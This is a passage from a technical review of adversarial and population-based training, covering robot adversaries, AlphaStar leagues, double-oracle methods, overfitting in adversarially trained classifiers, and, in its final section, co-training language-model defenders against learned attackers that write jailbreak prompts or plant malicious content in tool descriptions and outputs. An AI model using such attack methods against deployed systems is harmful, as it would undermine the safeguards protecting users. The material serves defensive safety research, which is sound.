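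Vinitsky and colleagues tried the method on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. At every step, the adversary added its action to the robot's, with up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength. The researchers limited the two actions separately, because otherwise a robot could cancel the adversary by always pushing as hard as possible. They trained each version with ten random seeds and the same number of simulated steps, however many adversaries it had.

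The swap test ran each finished agent against adversaries from other seeds. Agents trained against one adversary earned high returns against that adversary but did very badly against those from other seeds. All the adversaries could make the same perturbations, so the agents had overfit within the perturbation space. Agents trained against three adversaries performed about equally well whichever seed the adversaries came from.

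There are two reasons not to read too much into the second result. Each score in the three-adversary test is an average over the three adversaries from a seed, which could hide one that does serious damage. The adversaries may also simply have been weak, since each had only a third of the practice. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and they answer it with tests that involve no adversary at all. They changed the friction of different parts of the robot's body and of the floor in eight combinations that they had kept out of training. These tests probably lie outside the perturbation space. The average returns were:

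| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

On Hopper, going from one adversary to three raised the return by 75%. The gains on the other robots were small. On Half-Cheetah, five adversaries gave a 13% higher return than one. On Ant, three gave a 2% higher return than one, and five gave no gain. Domain randomisation had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on random values of mass and friction, the kind of change the tests used. It still failed on Half-Cheetah because the robot had learned to do well at very low friction at the expense of everything else. A different range of friction values fixed the problem.

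The average scores combine very different results on individual tests. On five of the eight Hopper tests, agents trained against three adversaries earned between 2080 and 2240, well above the roughly 1600 that domain randomisation achieved. On the other three they earned about 600, hardly more than the roughly 550 earned by an agent trained without an adversary, while domain randomisation earned almost 1700. Domain randomisation earned about 1560 on its worst Hopper test, compared with about 600 for training against three adversaries. On the two hardest Ant tests, agents trained against one adversary did slightly better than those trained against three or five, although results varied widely between seeds. Training against a population of adversaries therefore improved average performance under unfamiliar conditions more clearly than it improved worst-case performance.

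On Hopper, the held-out return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined up to eleven, the most that fit in memory. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that in larger populations each adversary gets too little training, so the agent learns to exploit weak adversaries, but they did not show this.

They also do not know why populations help. Several adversaries may approximate the mixed strategy that the wind game requires, or a larger group may just be more likely to contain one strong member. They suggest that giving a single adversary a random number as input could distinguish the two explanations. If it learned to send a north wind for some numbers and a south wind for others, and the population's advantage disappeared, mixing would be the likely reason populations help.

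Later methods change how training selects adversaries. Sampling them with equal probability optimises the agent's average performance over the population, so the agent can still neglect a rare threat. If one adversary in five sends a south wind, bracing north earns 8 on average and beats the careful stance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains only on the few adversaries that currently hurt the agent most. With the worst two of the five, bracing north would earn 5 and the careful stance 7, so the agent would learn to be careful. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) approximates a mixed equilibrium by repeatedly sampling policies for both sides instead of using a fixed group of adversaries.

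### Keeping past opponents

Old versions of the adversary are another source of variety. Using them takes almost no extra work, because co-training produces a new version in every round and normally discards the old one. If the robot faced a north wind in one round and a south wind in the next, training on both sets q to one half, and the careful stance becomes the best reply.

The technique comes from games, where programs that train against themselves often lose the ability to beat earlier versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player that favours rock switches to paper, then scissors, and eventually back to rock. Fictitious self-play addresses this by training each new version against a mixture of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium if every version is a best reply to the mixture it trained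 against.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, measures the effect of training against past opponents in AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent's win rate against its most difficult past version was 46% with pure self-play and around 70% with every method that kept past opponents. But fictitious self-play on its own produced much weaker players, with an Elo rating (a measure of strength based on game results) of 1143, compared with 1519 for self-play. Old opponents take up practice time that the agent could have spent on strong current ones. A half-and-half mixture of self-play and past opponents, which chose past opponents more often the more they beat the agent, reached 1540 without forgetting how to beat past versions.

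Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied past opponents in Core War, a game in which two programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A language model proposed changes to a program, and an evolutionary search kept the versions that fought best. The researchers first evolved one program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs could beat or tie 96.3% of the human ones, but a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% on average because it had specialised in its one opponent.

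They then ran the search for many rounds, evolving each new program against the winners of the previous K rounds. Raising K from 1 to 10 cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners by 77%. But for every K, even K = 1, the winners could beat or tie a growing share of unseen human programs as the rounds went on. Training against a single opponent that keeps changing can therefore produce general skill, which one would not expect from the wind game alone. It may have helped that every search started from all the earlier winners, which kept old solutions available even after they were dropped as opponents.

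*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that depart further from the expected pattern. In this study, a controller steers two turbines while an adversary falsifies their sensor readings. The researchers compared training against only the latest adversary, training against a collection of all past adversaries plus random noise, and updating both sides at once. They then tested the best controller from each method against the best adversaries from all the methods. The controller trained against only the latest adversary produced at least 7.9% more power than uncoordinated turbines in every test. The other controllers' worst results included losses of 32% and 39%.

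The result supports discarding old adversaries less strongly than it appears to. Controllers trained by that method kept losing abilities. One could no longer cope with ordinary noise, and another did badly with accurate sensors. Quick and colleagues found a good one by testing every version against all the adversaries its training had produced, so the old adversaries helped select the controller even though they weren't used to train it. Controllers trained on the whole collection of adversaries did best with accurate sensors and with random noise in nearly every round. Quick and colleagues also warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

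### Adding opponents that look only for flaws

Past opponents can only repeat weaknesses that somebody has already found. DeepMind reports that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft players, and its solution was to add exploiters, agents that don't try to play well in general but only to expose flaws in others. AlphaStar trained in a league with three types of agent:

- Main agents, which try to beat everyone. They play against themselves and against past versions of every agent in the league.
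- Main exploiters, which play only against the current main agents and look for ways to beat them.
- League exploiters, which play against the whole league and look for weaknesses that all its members share.

The developers periodically reset the exploiters to the policy they started from, which imitates human players. After a reset, an exploiter may find a new trick instead of refining the old one, as it otherwise tends to. Its finished versions stay in the league, so a main agent that forgets how to counter an old trick loses games. The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and it produced almost 900 distinct players over 44 days.

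In a smaller version of the experiment, the main agents had a rating of 1540 when they trained alone, 1693 with main exploiters, and 1824 when league exploiters were added. A measure of how well the whole league performed against the other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. This second measure is a more direct test of robustness, because a league scores well only if rival leagues can't find strategies that beat it. The final program ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. But its opponents didn't know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the exploiters by giving each a specific goal, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

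In robot training, the adversary already resembles a main exploiter, since it earns reward only when the robot fails. The league also resets its exploiters, keeps a permanent record of what each one found, and searches for weaknesses that several generations share.

An agent that has to cope with both different opponents and different environments needs variety in both during training. A racing agent might beat a certain rival on most tracks but lose to it on tracks with sharp turns. MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan's thesis, keeps a population of opponents and stores, for each one, the levels on which the agent has high regret against that opponent. In a racing game and a laser tag game, the hardest combination was not always the opponent and level that were hardest on average.

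### The double oracle method

All these methods leave open how much practice each opponent should get. The double oracle method calculates it. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) credits the method to McMahan and coauthors, who published it in 2003. It works on games with far too many strategies to list, by building up a small table of the ones that matter:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side.
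2. Play every strategy of the agent against every strategy of the adversary, and record the returns in a table.
3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table, which gives a mixed strategy for each side.
4. Search the whole game, not just the table, for each side's best reply to the other side's mixture.
5. Add these replies to the table and return to step 2. Stop when neither side can find a reply that does better than its current mixture.

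In the wind game, starting from a robot that braces north and an adversary that sends a north wind, the method takes four rounds:

| Round | Robot's stances in the table | Winds in the table | Robot's return at equilibrium | Better reply found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brace north | North | 10 | South wind |
| 2 | Brace north | North, south | 0 | Brace south |
| 3 | Brace north, brace south | North, south | 5 | Careful stance |
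| 4 | All three | North, south | 7 | None |

The most important round is the third, where the robot has only two stances to choose from, so each side tosses a coin and the robot earns 5 on average. The coin toss makes both winds equally likely, and the careful stance is the best reply to that mixture. Simple co-training might never produce such a mixture. Because step 4 searches the whole game, the final result is an equilibrium of the whole game, even if the table contains only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies.

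That guarantee depends on finding true best replies. For robots and video games, researchers search for them with reinforcement learning, and the method is then called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *CyGym* (2025) explains this version and applies it to the defence of computer networks. If training fails to find a better reply, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Researchers also limit the number of rounds to save time, as *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) does, so the process may stop before it reaches an equilibrium. *DiffFP* (2025) adds that a limited budget cuts every round of training short, which fills the population with half-trained policies. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected much the same problem in their larger groups.

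Calculated mixtures can also bring back overfitting to a single opponent. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses a language model to write strategies as code, suggests that the equilibrium often puts most of its probability on the newest and strongest opponent. The next strategy then trains mainly against that opponent and may be fragile against the rest of the population. An equilibrium of the payoff table contains only as much variety as the current strategies make necessary, which may be less than the agent needs against opponents nobody has found yet.

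### Does the 2020 result hold up?

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent repetition of this comparison. The study trained teams of cooperating StarCraft units on six maps while an adversary replaced some of the units' actions with harmful ones. It compared a single learned adversary with a population in the style of Vinitsky and colleagues. It also introduced an attack called Wolfpack, which disrupts one unit and then the units that come to its aid. The table gives average win rates in per cent over the six maps. The evolved attackers in the fourth column strike one unit at a time. All the learned attackers in the tests came from separate training runs.

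| Trained against | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| One learned adversary | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| Population of adversaries | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Wolfpack | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The population beat the single adversary in every column, which agrees with the 2020 result, but the margins are only 2 to 8 points and the spreads across five seeds overlap. Random attacks, which involve no learning, prepared the teams better for Wolfpack than either the population or the single adversary did. Training against Wolfpack worked best by a wide margin, even against the other attacks. Wolfpack can coordinate strikes on several units, so in this experiment the adversary's abilities mattered more than the number of adversaries.

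*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies software security, using a language model as the attacker and another as the defender. The attacker writes a working change to a program and hides a known type of security flaw in it, and the defender reviews the change. The attacker earns reward only if the flaw can be exploited. On four unfamiliar applications, where guessing would give 50%, reviewers trained in a single attacker–defender pair judged 61.4% of changes correctly. A reviewer trained in populations of four attackers and four defenders, with the same training budget, judged 64.8% correctly.

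Most of that gain came from the scoring method rather than the number of opponents. Pahwa and colleagues score each model against a fellow member of its population that faced the same task and the same opponents, so that a model gets no credit for drawing an easy case. When they kept the populations but compared each model with the average over all cases, the result was 62.5%, barely above the 62.2% of four reviewers trained without co-training. The populations contributed more on a second task, filtering requests designed to make a language model misbehave. The attack success rate there was 8.2% with a single pair, 5.9% with populations and ordinary scoring, and 4.6% with the full method. Variety also mattered, since accuracy on the unfamiliar applications fell by 1.2 points when the researchers stopped both replacing weak members and rewarding differences between members.

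A single adversary that keeps learning has also reduced overfitting in driving. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a smaller gap between training and test performance when the adversary kept adapting to the driver's failures, and attributes this to the variety of failures the adversary found.

Recent experiments thus mostly support the direction of the 2020 result, but none showed as stark a contrast as its swap test. That test takes little enough compute to run routinely on any trained agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the harder test, in which a new adversary is trained against each frozen agent, to a two-player game. League training and PSRO produced agents that were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained without an opponent, but the new adversary still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.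 Against agents from a league, it won 94% of games from each side of the board, compared with 96% from one side and 91% from the other against agents that had simply learned by playing each other.

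## Keeping the adversary strong and the training stable

Even with a well-chosen perturbation space, reward and number of adversaries, training can go wrong and produce a fragile agent. The adversary may search too weakly or stop learning, and the agent may memorise its training data or lose skills it once had. These failures often don't show up in ordinary training scores, which sometimes even improve.

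### One-step attacks and sudden collapse

Image classifiers provide the clearest example of an adversary that searches too weakly. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the adversary looks for the change δ to an image x that most increases the classifier's loss on the correct class y. The cheapest way is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction given by the gradient:

δ = ε · sign( ∇ loss(f(x), y) )

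Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient each time and pulls back any pixel that has moved too far:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇ loss(f(x + δ), y) ), −ε, ε )

Every step needs another gradient, so training against a ten-step attack takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked whether one step could be enough. They trained CIFAR10 classifiers with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and tested them with a 50-step attack:

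| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under 50-step attack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 8 |
| One step of size ε from a random start | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12 |
| One step of size 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| One step of size 2ε from a random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
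| Seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

In the runs that ended at zero, the classifier was fairly robust until its accuracy under the 50-step attack collapsed within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), though it still resisted the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Both attacks obey the same limit on pixel changes, so the overfitting occurs inside the perturbation space.

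They suspect that the one-step changes are too uniform. A step of size ε from the original image moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, up or down. A step of 2ε from a random start does the same, because every pixel overshoots the limit and is clipped back to it. The classifier then learns to resist only changes of that size. The changes that defeat a collapsed classifier tend to be smaller than ε, which is consistent with this explanation. A random start with a moderate step also exposes the classifier to changes between −ε and ε.

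Detecting the collapse takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, the designer runs a five-step attack on one small batch of training images and stops training if accuracy suddenly drops.

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups by approach, such as adding randomness to the attack or adapting its step size. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods under equal conditions, using a strong standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. The best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy on CIFAR10 in 43 to 49 minutes of training, while a multi-step method took 117 minutes to reach 50.5%. Some methods are still unreliable. ELLE averaged 32.5% across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where the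 multi-step method scored 26.9%.

### What happens during a collapse

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the network every 100 batches to follow a collapse closely. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step attack also rose, to 86%, so a check with too few steps can miss the collapse.

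Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do. The averaged network kept its robustness throughout the event. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Training follows the loss, so almost nothing pushes the weights back once they have drifted. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the classifier to a network with a trojan, since it fits the training attack itself much as the trojaned network learns its trigger.

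Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, whereas in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average had already gone bad, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

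The reset works only if the average stays robust. Under plain one-step training the average eventually drifts too, so Pan adds penalties that keep the network's outputs on original and altered images close together. Half of the CIFAR10 runs with these penalties collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. Those four averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step training. Four runs are weak evidence, since a true failure rate as high as 53% could still produce four successes. In one other run, robustness on the test images disappeared while accuracy under the ten-step attack on held-out images stayed high, so the check that triggers the resets can miss a collapse.

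### Robustness that peaks and then declines

A stronger training attack prevents sudden collapse, but robustness can still decline gradually. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR10 classifier against a ten-step attack for much longer than it needed. Its error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% about halfway through, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while its error on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. When they continued training a published ImageNet classifier, its error under attack rose from 62.7% at its best to 85.5%.

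In the CIFAR10 run, accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the robust overfitting, since the error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Testing on the training images with a stronger attack would not have revealed it either, because robust overfitting appears under the same attack as in training, but only on images the classifier has not trained on. Catastrophic overfitting does appear on training images once the designer uses a stronger attack. A designer therefore needs to test both with a stronger attack and on held-out images.

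The remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout the run, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error on them. For a smaller network, this version had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version from the run. None of the other standard remedies they tried beat early stopping on its own. Penalties on large weights left a final error of at least 53%, and blanking out patches of the training images left 48.8%. Only extra data gave a clear further gain, with early stopping and 500,000 additional images labelled by a standard classifier reducing the error to 40.2%.

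Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, then one of the leading methods, had a reported error of 43.4%, but that figure came from a version saved before the decline. Ordinary adversarial training did just as well when stopped at its best point. If one method is measured at its peak and another at the end of its run, the difference in their results can be due more to when training stopped than to the methods themselves.

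Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation for the decline. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels belong to both cars and trucks. They help the classifier rule out birds and frogs, but they also raise the score for truck when the picture shows a car. The standard training target gives the correct class 100% and every other class zero, so once the loss is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to stop relying on shared features. In their experiments, networks relied on shared features most when robustness peaked and less as it declined. The decline was worse when the training attack could make larger changes, and milder when a teacher network supplied softer targets, such as mostly car with a little truck. These measurements show that robustness and reliance on shared features rise and fall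 together, but not that losing the features causes the decline.

Robust overfitting remains a practical concern. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a newer optimiser speeds up the early part of training but doesn't prevent the later decline. It recommends choosing which version to keep by measuring accuracy on held-out images under all the relevant kinds of attack. Pan and Yao chose the best saved version both with and without weight averaging, and averaging still raised accuracy after multi-step training from 44.3% to 50.5%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes both early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

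*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the zero-sum form of ordinary adversarial training, in which both sides use the same smooth loss as a stand-in for classification errors. In the paper's alternative, the adversary directly tries to make a wrong class score higher than the right one, while the classifier still trains on the smooth loss. This makes the contest no longer zero-sum, and robust overfitting disappeared in the experiments.

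Choosing among saved versions also helps with agents. Quick and colleagues found their best wind-turbine controller this way, because later versions kept losing abilities. But the final test needs different levels from those used for choosing, since the chosen version may have scored well on those partly by luck.

### Learned designers that stop learning

An adversary that builds whole environments has a harder learning problem than one that alters pixels, because it has no gradient to follow from the agent's loss back to the level. PAIRED rewards such an adversary with the gap in return between a second agent (the antagonist) and the agent being trained. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined why PAIRED often does worse in practice than its theory suggests. In a maze, the adversary must set more than 169 parameters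 before it receives a reward, which makes it hard to attribute the reward to particular choices. Both agents also keep learning, so a maze that once earned a high reward may later earn little.

In the maze experiments, the adversary settled on a narrow range of designs too early. The entropy of its choices collapsed during training, and in one setting its mazes became emptier and emptier. The researchers fixed this by giving the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, which the default settings lacked. Monette and colleagues give their adversary a similar entropy term.

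Another failure occurred in a car-racing simulator, where the adversary draws the track. The antagonist pulled ahead early, and the agent never caught up. Since the adversary was rewarded for the gap between them, it had no incentive to draw anything harder than the simple tracks where the gap was already wide. After 5 million steps, the agent still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily. Mediratta and colleagues therefore used behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to imitate the antagonist by adding a penalty whenever the two would choose different actions in the same situation.

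They trained agents on mazes with at most 25 blocks, then tested both fixes on twelve unfamiliar mazes. Agents trained with standard PAIRED reached the goal in 24% of trials. Adding the entropy bonus raised this to 45%, and adding both the bonus and cloning raised it to 59%. Cloning alone gave 18%, so cloning helped only when the adversary was also producing varied mazes.

The best form of cloning depended on the task. In car racing, having each agent clone the other worked best and outperformed the best existing curriculum method. In the 25-block mazes, this two-way cloning did worse than the entropy bonus alone. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without any cloning. Cloning could also make PAIRED underestimate regret, which happens on mazes that both agents handle equally badly.

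The researchers also tried replacing the learned adversary with ACCEL's random edits to stored levels, while still scoring levels by the gap between the two agents. In mazes, this did worse than the entropy bonus. With a two-legged walker, it did better than standard PAIRED but worse than ACCEL.

### Forgetting, cycling and level replay

Even when both sides keep learning, they may only cycle through the same strategies, like the robot and the wind in the earlier example. Training against past opponents can break such a cycle, and when the adversary chooses levels, training on past levels can too.

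Prioritised level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest scores, such as estimated regret. For each run, the method randomly either replays a stored level, favouring high scores, or generates a new one, then updates the level's score. If the agent has begun to fail a stored level, the score should rise, so the level is replayed more often. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* compares stored levels to an adversary's past strategies, which makes replay similar to fictitious self-play. The protection is incomplete because a level that drops out of the store returns only if the generator happens to produce it again.

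The same work proposes robust prioritised level replay, in which the agent learns only from replayed levels instead of learning from every run as it does in the original method. This looks wasteful because the agent still plays new random levels so that the method can score them.

The maze policies compared earlier show why this can help. The policy that usually fails the hard maze still has the higher average if fewer than about 18% of the mazes are hard. If replay supplies a tenth of the training levels, all hard, and the random generator almost never builds a hard maze, only about 10% of the training levels are hard, so training favours that policy. If the agent learns only from replayed levels, the easy random mazes no longer outweigh the hard ones.

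The general result concerns an agent that takes a share p of its training from levels chosen for regret and the rest from random levels. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, then

agent's largest regret ≤ minimax regret + 2(B₊ − B₋)(1 − p)

where B₊ and B₋ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p at one half, the extra term equals 1, so the bound rules out nothing. When the agent learns only from chosen levels, p is 1 and the extra term vanishes.

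Agents trained with robust replay solved more unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with domain randomisation or the original replay method, given the same number of updates. In car racing, the researchers trained agents on randomly drawn tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. Robust replay clearly beat the original method with only half as many updates. Its agents also tended to have higher minimum returns than the alternatives, and the minimum is closer to a worst-case measure than the average is. Adding replay to PAIRED improved its results on the same circuits considerably, but it still did worse than domain randomisation.

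These results support learning from fewer, better-chosen levels, but the bound has the same weaknesses as PAIRED's guarantee because training may never reach an equilibrium and the regret estimates may be wrong. Replay is also limited to the levels its generator produces.

### What to log during a run

Logging once per epoch can be too infrequent to catch the warning signs of a collapse. In Pan's experiments, the directions of the one-step and multi-step attacks began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, and an epoch was about 380 batches. The table lists measurements that help distinguish the failures described above. For agents, the stronger attack can be an adversary that trains for longer against a frozen copy of the agent.

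| What to log | Warning pattern | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance under the training attack and a stronger one, on training data | Falls sharply under the stronger attack only | Overfitting to a weak adversary | Return to an earlier version and vary or strengthen the attack |
| Performance under the training attack, on training and held-out data | Improves on training data, worsens on held-out data | Robust overfitting | Keep the best version on held-out data and average the weights |
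| Entropy of the adversary's choices and complexity of its levels | Both fall | The adversary has settled on a few designs | Add an entropy bonus |
| Returns of the agent and the antagonist | The gap stays wide while levels get simpler | The agent has fallen behind | Add cloning or replay |
| Returns on a fixed set of old levels | Rise and fall repeatedly | Forgetting or cycling | Replay old levels or past opponents |
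| Final results across several random seeds | A few runs fail completely | Unstable training | Report every run and look for the point where the failed ones diverged |

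## Training language-model agents against a learned attacker

Co-training also works with language models. The defender is the model that developers want to make safe. The attacker is another language model, or the same one in a different role, and it learns to write prompts that make the defender misbehave. The attacker keeps learning for as long as the defender does, whereas Hu et al. and Dabas et al. drew their attack prompts from a fixed source.

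### A round of co-training

A typical round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a short request, called a seed, and rewrites it as a prompt. Some seeds are harmful and others are harmless.
2. The defender answers the prompt.
3. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the answer.
4. Both sides update. The attacker becomes more likely to write prompts like those that beat the defender, and the defender becomes more likely to give answers like those the judge scored highly.

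The harmless seeds keep the defender from learning to refuse everything. On these seeds, the attacker wins if it makes the request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it. In most versions, the judge also checks that the prompt keeps the meaning of the seed, since the attacker could otherwise win by asking for something else. A further penalty grows as either model drifts from its starting version, which keeps the attacker's prompts readable. These limits restrict the perturbation space to rewordings of the seeds in ordinary language.

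Several of the methods below update the models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

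*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that complete tasks over many steps with software tools. The attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return, and can put malicious content in any of them. The judge reads the full record of what the agent did and gives two scores, each +1 or −1, one for staying safe and one for completing the legitimate part of the task. The agent's reward is the sum of the two scores, so it earns 0 for abandoning a legitimate task to stay safe and 2 for finishing it safely. The attacker earns the negative of the agent's average reward over several runs.

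### One model or two

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains it through a zero-sum game over safety and refusals. They prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe, provided that a plain refusal always earns exactly zero and an unsafe answer earns less. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would switch to it and the defender would earn less than zero. That can't happen at equilibrium, because the defender can guarantee itself zero by refusing everything.

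Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that this guarantee concerns the defender's expected reward, so the defender could still occasionally give an unsafe answer. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If every prompt has at least one safe answer, such a defender never gives an unsafe one. In both proofs, "safe" means only that the judge's score isn't negative, and neither proof shows that training reaches the equilibrium.

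In the earlier wind example, the robot had to choose its stance before it knew the wind, so no stance was best in both winds. A language model, by contrast, reads the prompt before it answers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the defender could learn a separate answer for every prompt, and the prompt itself revealed whether the request was harmful, the defender's best policy wouldn't depend on the attacker. But a real network has to generalise from the prompts it was trained on, and the attacker determines which prompts those are, so if the attacker has only a few tricks, the defender gets no practice on others.

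Paulus and colleagues object to Self-RedTeam's use of one model as both attacker and defender, and to its zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when told to is unsafe as a defender, so they train two separate models. Wen and colleagues also train separate models, because training for the two roles requires conflicting changes to shared weights. Paulus and colleagues object to the zero-sum reward because it lets the attacker win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead earns reward when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The judge picks the better of two answers, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them individually.

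AdvGame gets much better safety results than Self-RedTeam, but it changes all these things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them matters. A zero-sum reward doesn't necessarily prevent good results, since Wen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use one for the main contest, with separate models, and report large improvements.

### Does an adapting attacker beat a fixed one?

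Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using separate copies as attacker and defender. The attacker first learned how to build tasks by training on about 20,000 examples, half of them adversarial. In one version of the experiment, it then stopped learning but kept writing new tasks for the defender. In the others, it continued to learn.

Some of these versions also used learnability, the idea of favouring levels that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Suppose the defender earns −2 in all four of its runs on one task, and earns +2 twice and −2 twice on another. The attacker gets a reward of 2 for the first task and 0 for the second, so it prefers the first. But the defender learns nothing from that task, because all its rewards there are equal. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply each task's updates by a weight:

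w = 1 + λ · (σ − σ̄) / max |σ − σ̄|

Here σ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task, σ̄ is the average of σ over all the tasks written from the same seed, and λ sets the strength of the effect. If the two tasks above are the only ones from that seed, the first gets a weight of 1 − λ and the second gets 1 + λ.

The table gives attack success rates on two safety benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench and MCP Security Bench, and the share of tasks completed on ALFWorld, a planning test with no attacks.

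| Training | Agent-SafetyBench, attack success (%) | MCP Security Bench, attack success (%) | ALFWorld, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1 | 60.4 | 30.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| Adapting attacker | 22.9 | 32.9 | 36.7 |
| Adapting, only attacker's updates weighted | 14.1 | 28.5 | 29.1 |
| Adapting, only defender's updates weighted | 15.5 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| Adapting, both weighted | 17.8 | 31.3 | 43.7 |

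Letting the attacker adapt reduced attack success on Agent-SafetyBench by a further 8 percentage points. The fixed attacker also wrote new tasks throughout, so this gain comes from the adaptation rather than from fresh tasks. Learnability weighting lowered the attack success rate to 17.8%. Weighting only one side's updates gave an even lower rate on this benchmark, but those agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, so the argument for weighting both sides depends on usefulness as well as safety.

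The advantage over a fixed attacker was much smaller on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that tools return. Attack success fell from 22.2% to 6.7% with the fixed attacker and to 6.2% with the full method. However, the agent completed more of the user's tasks while under attack, 66.5% compared with 61.4%.

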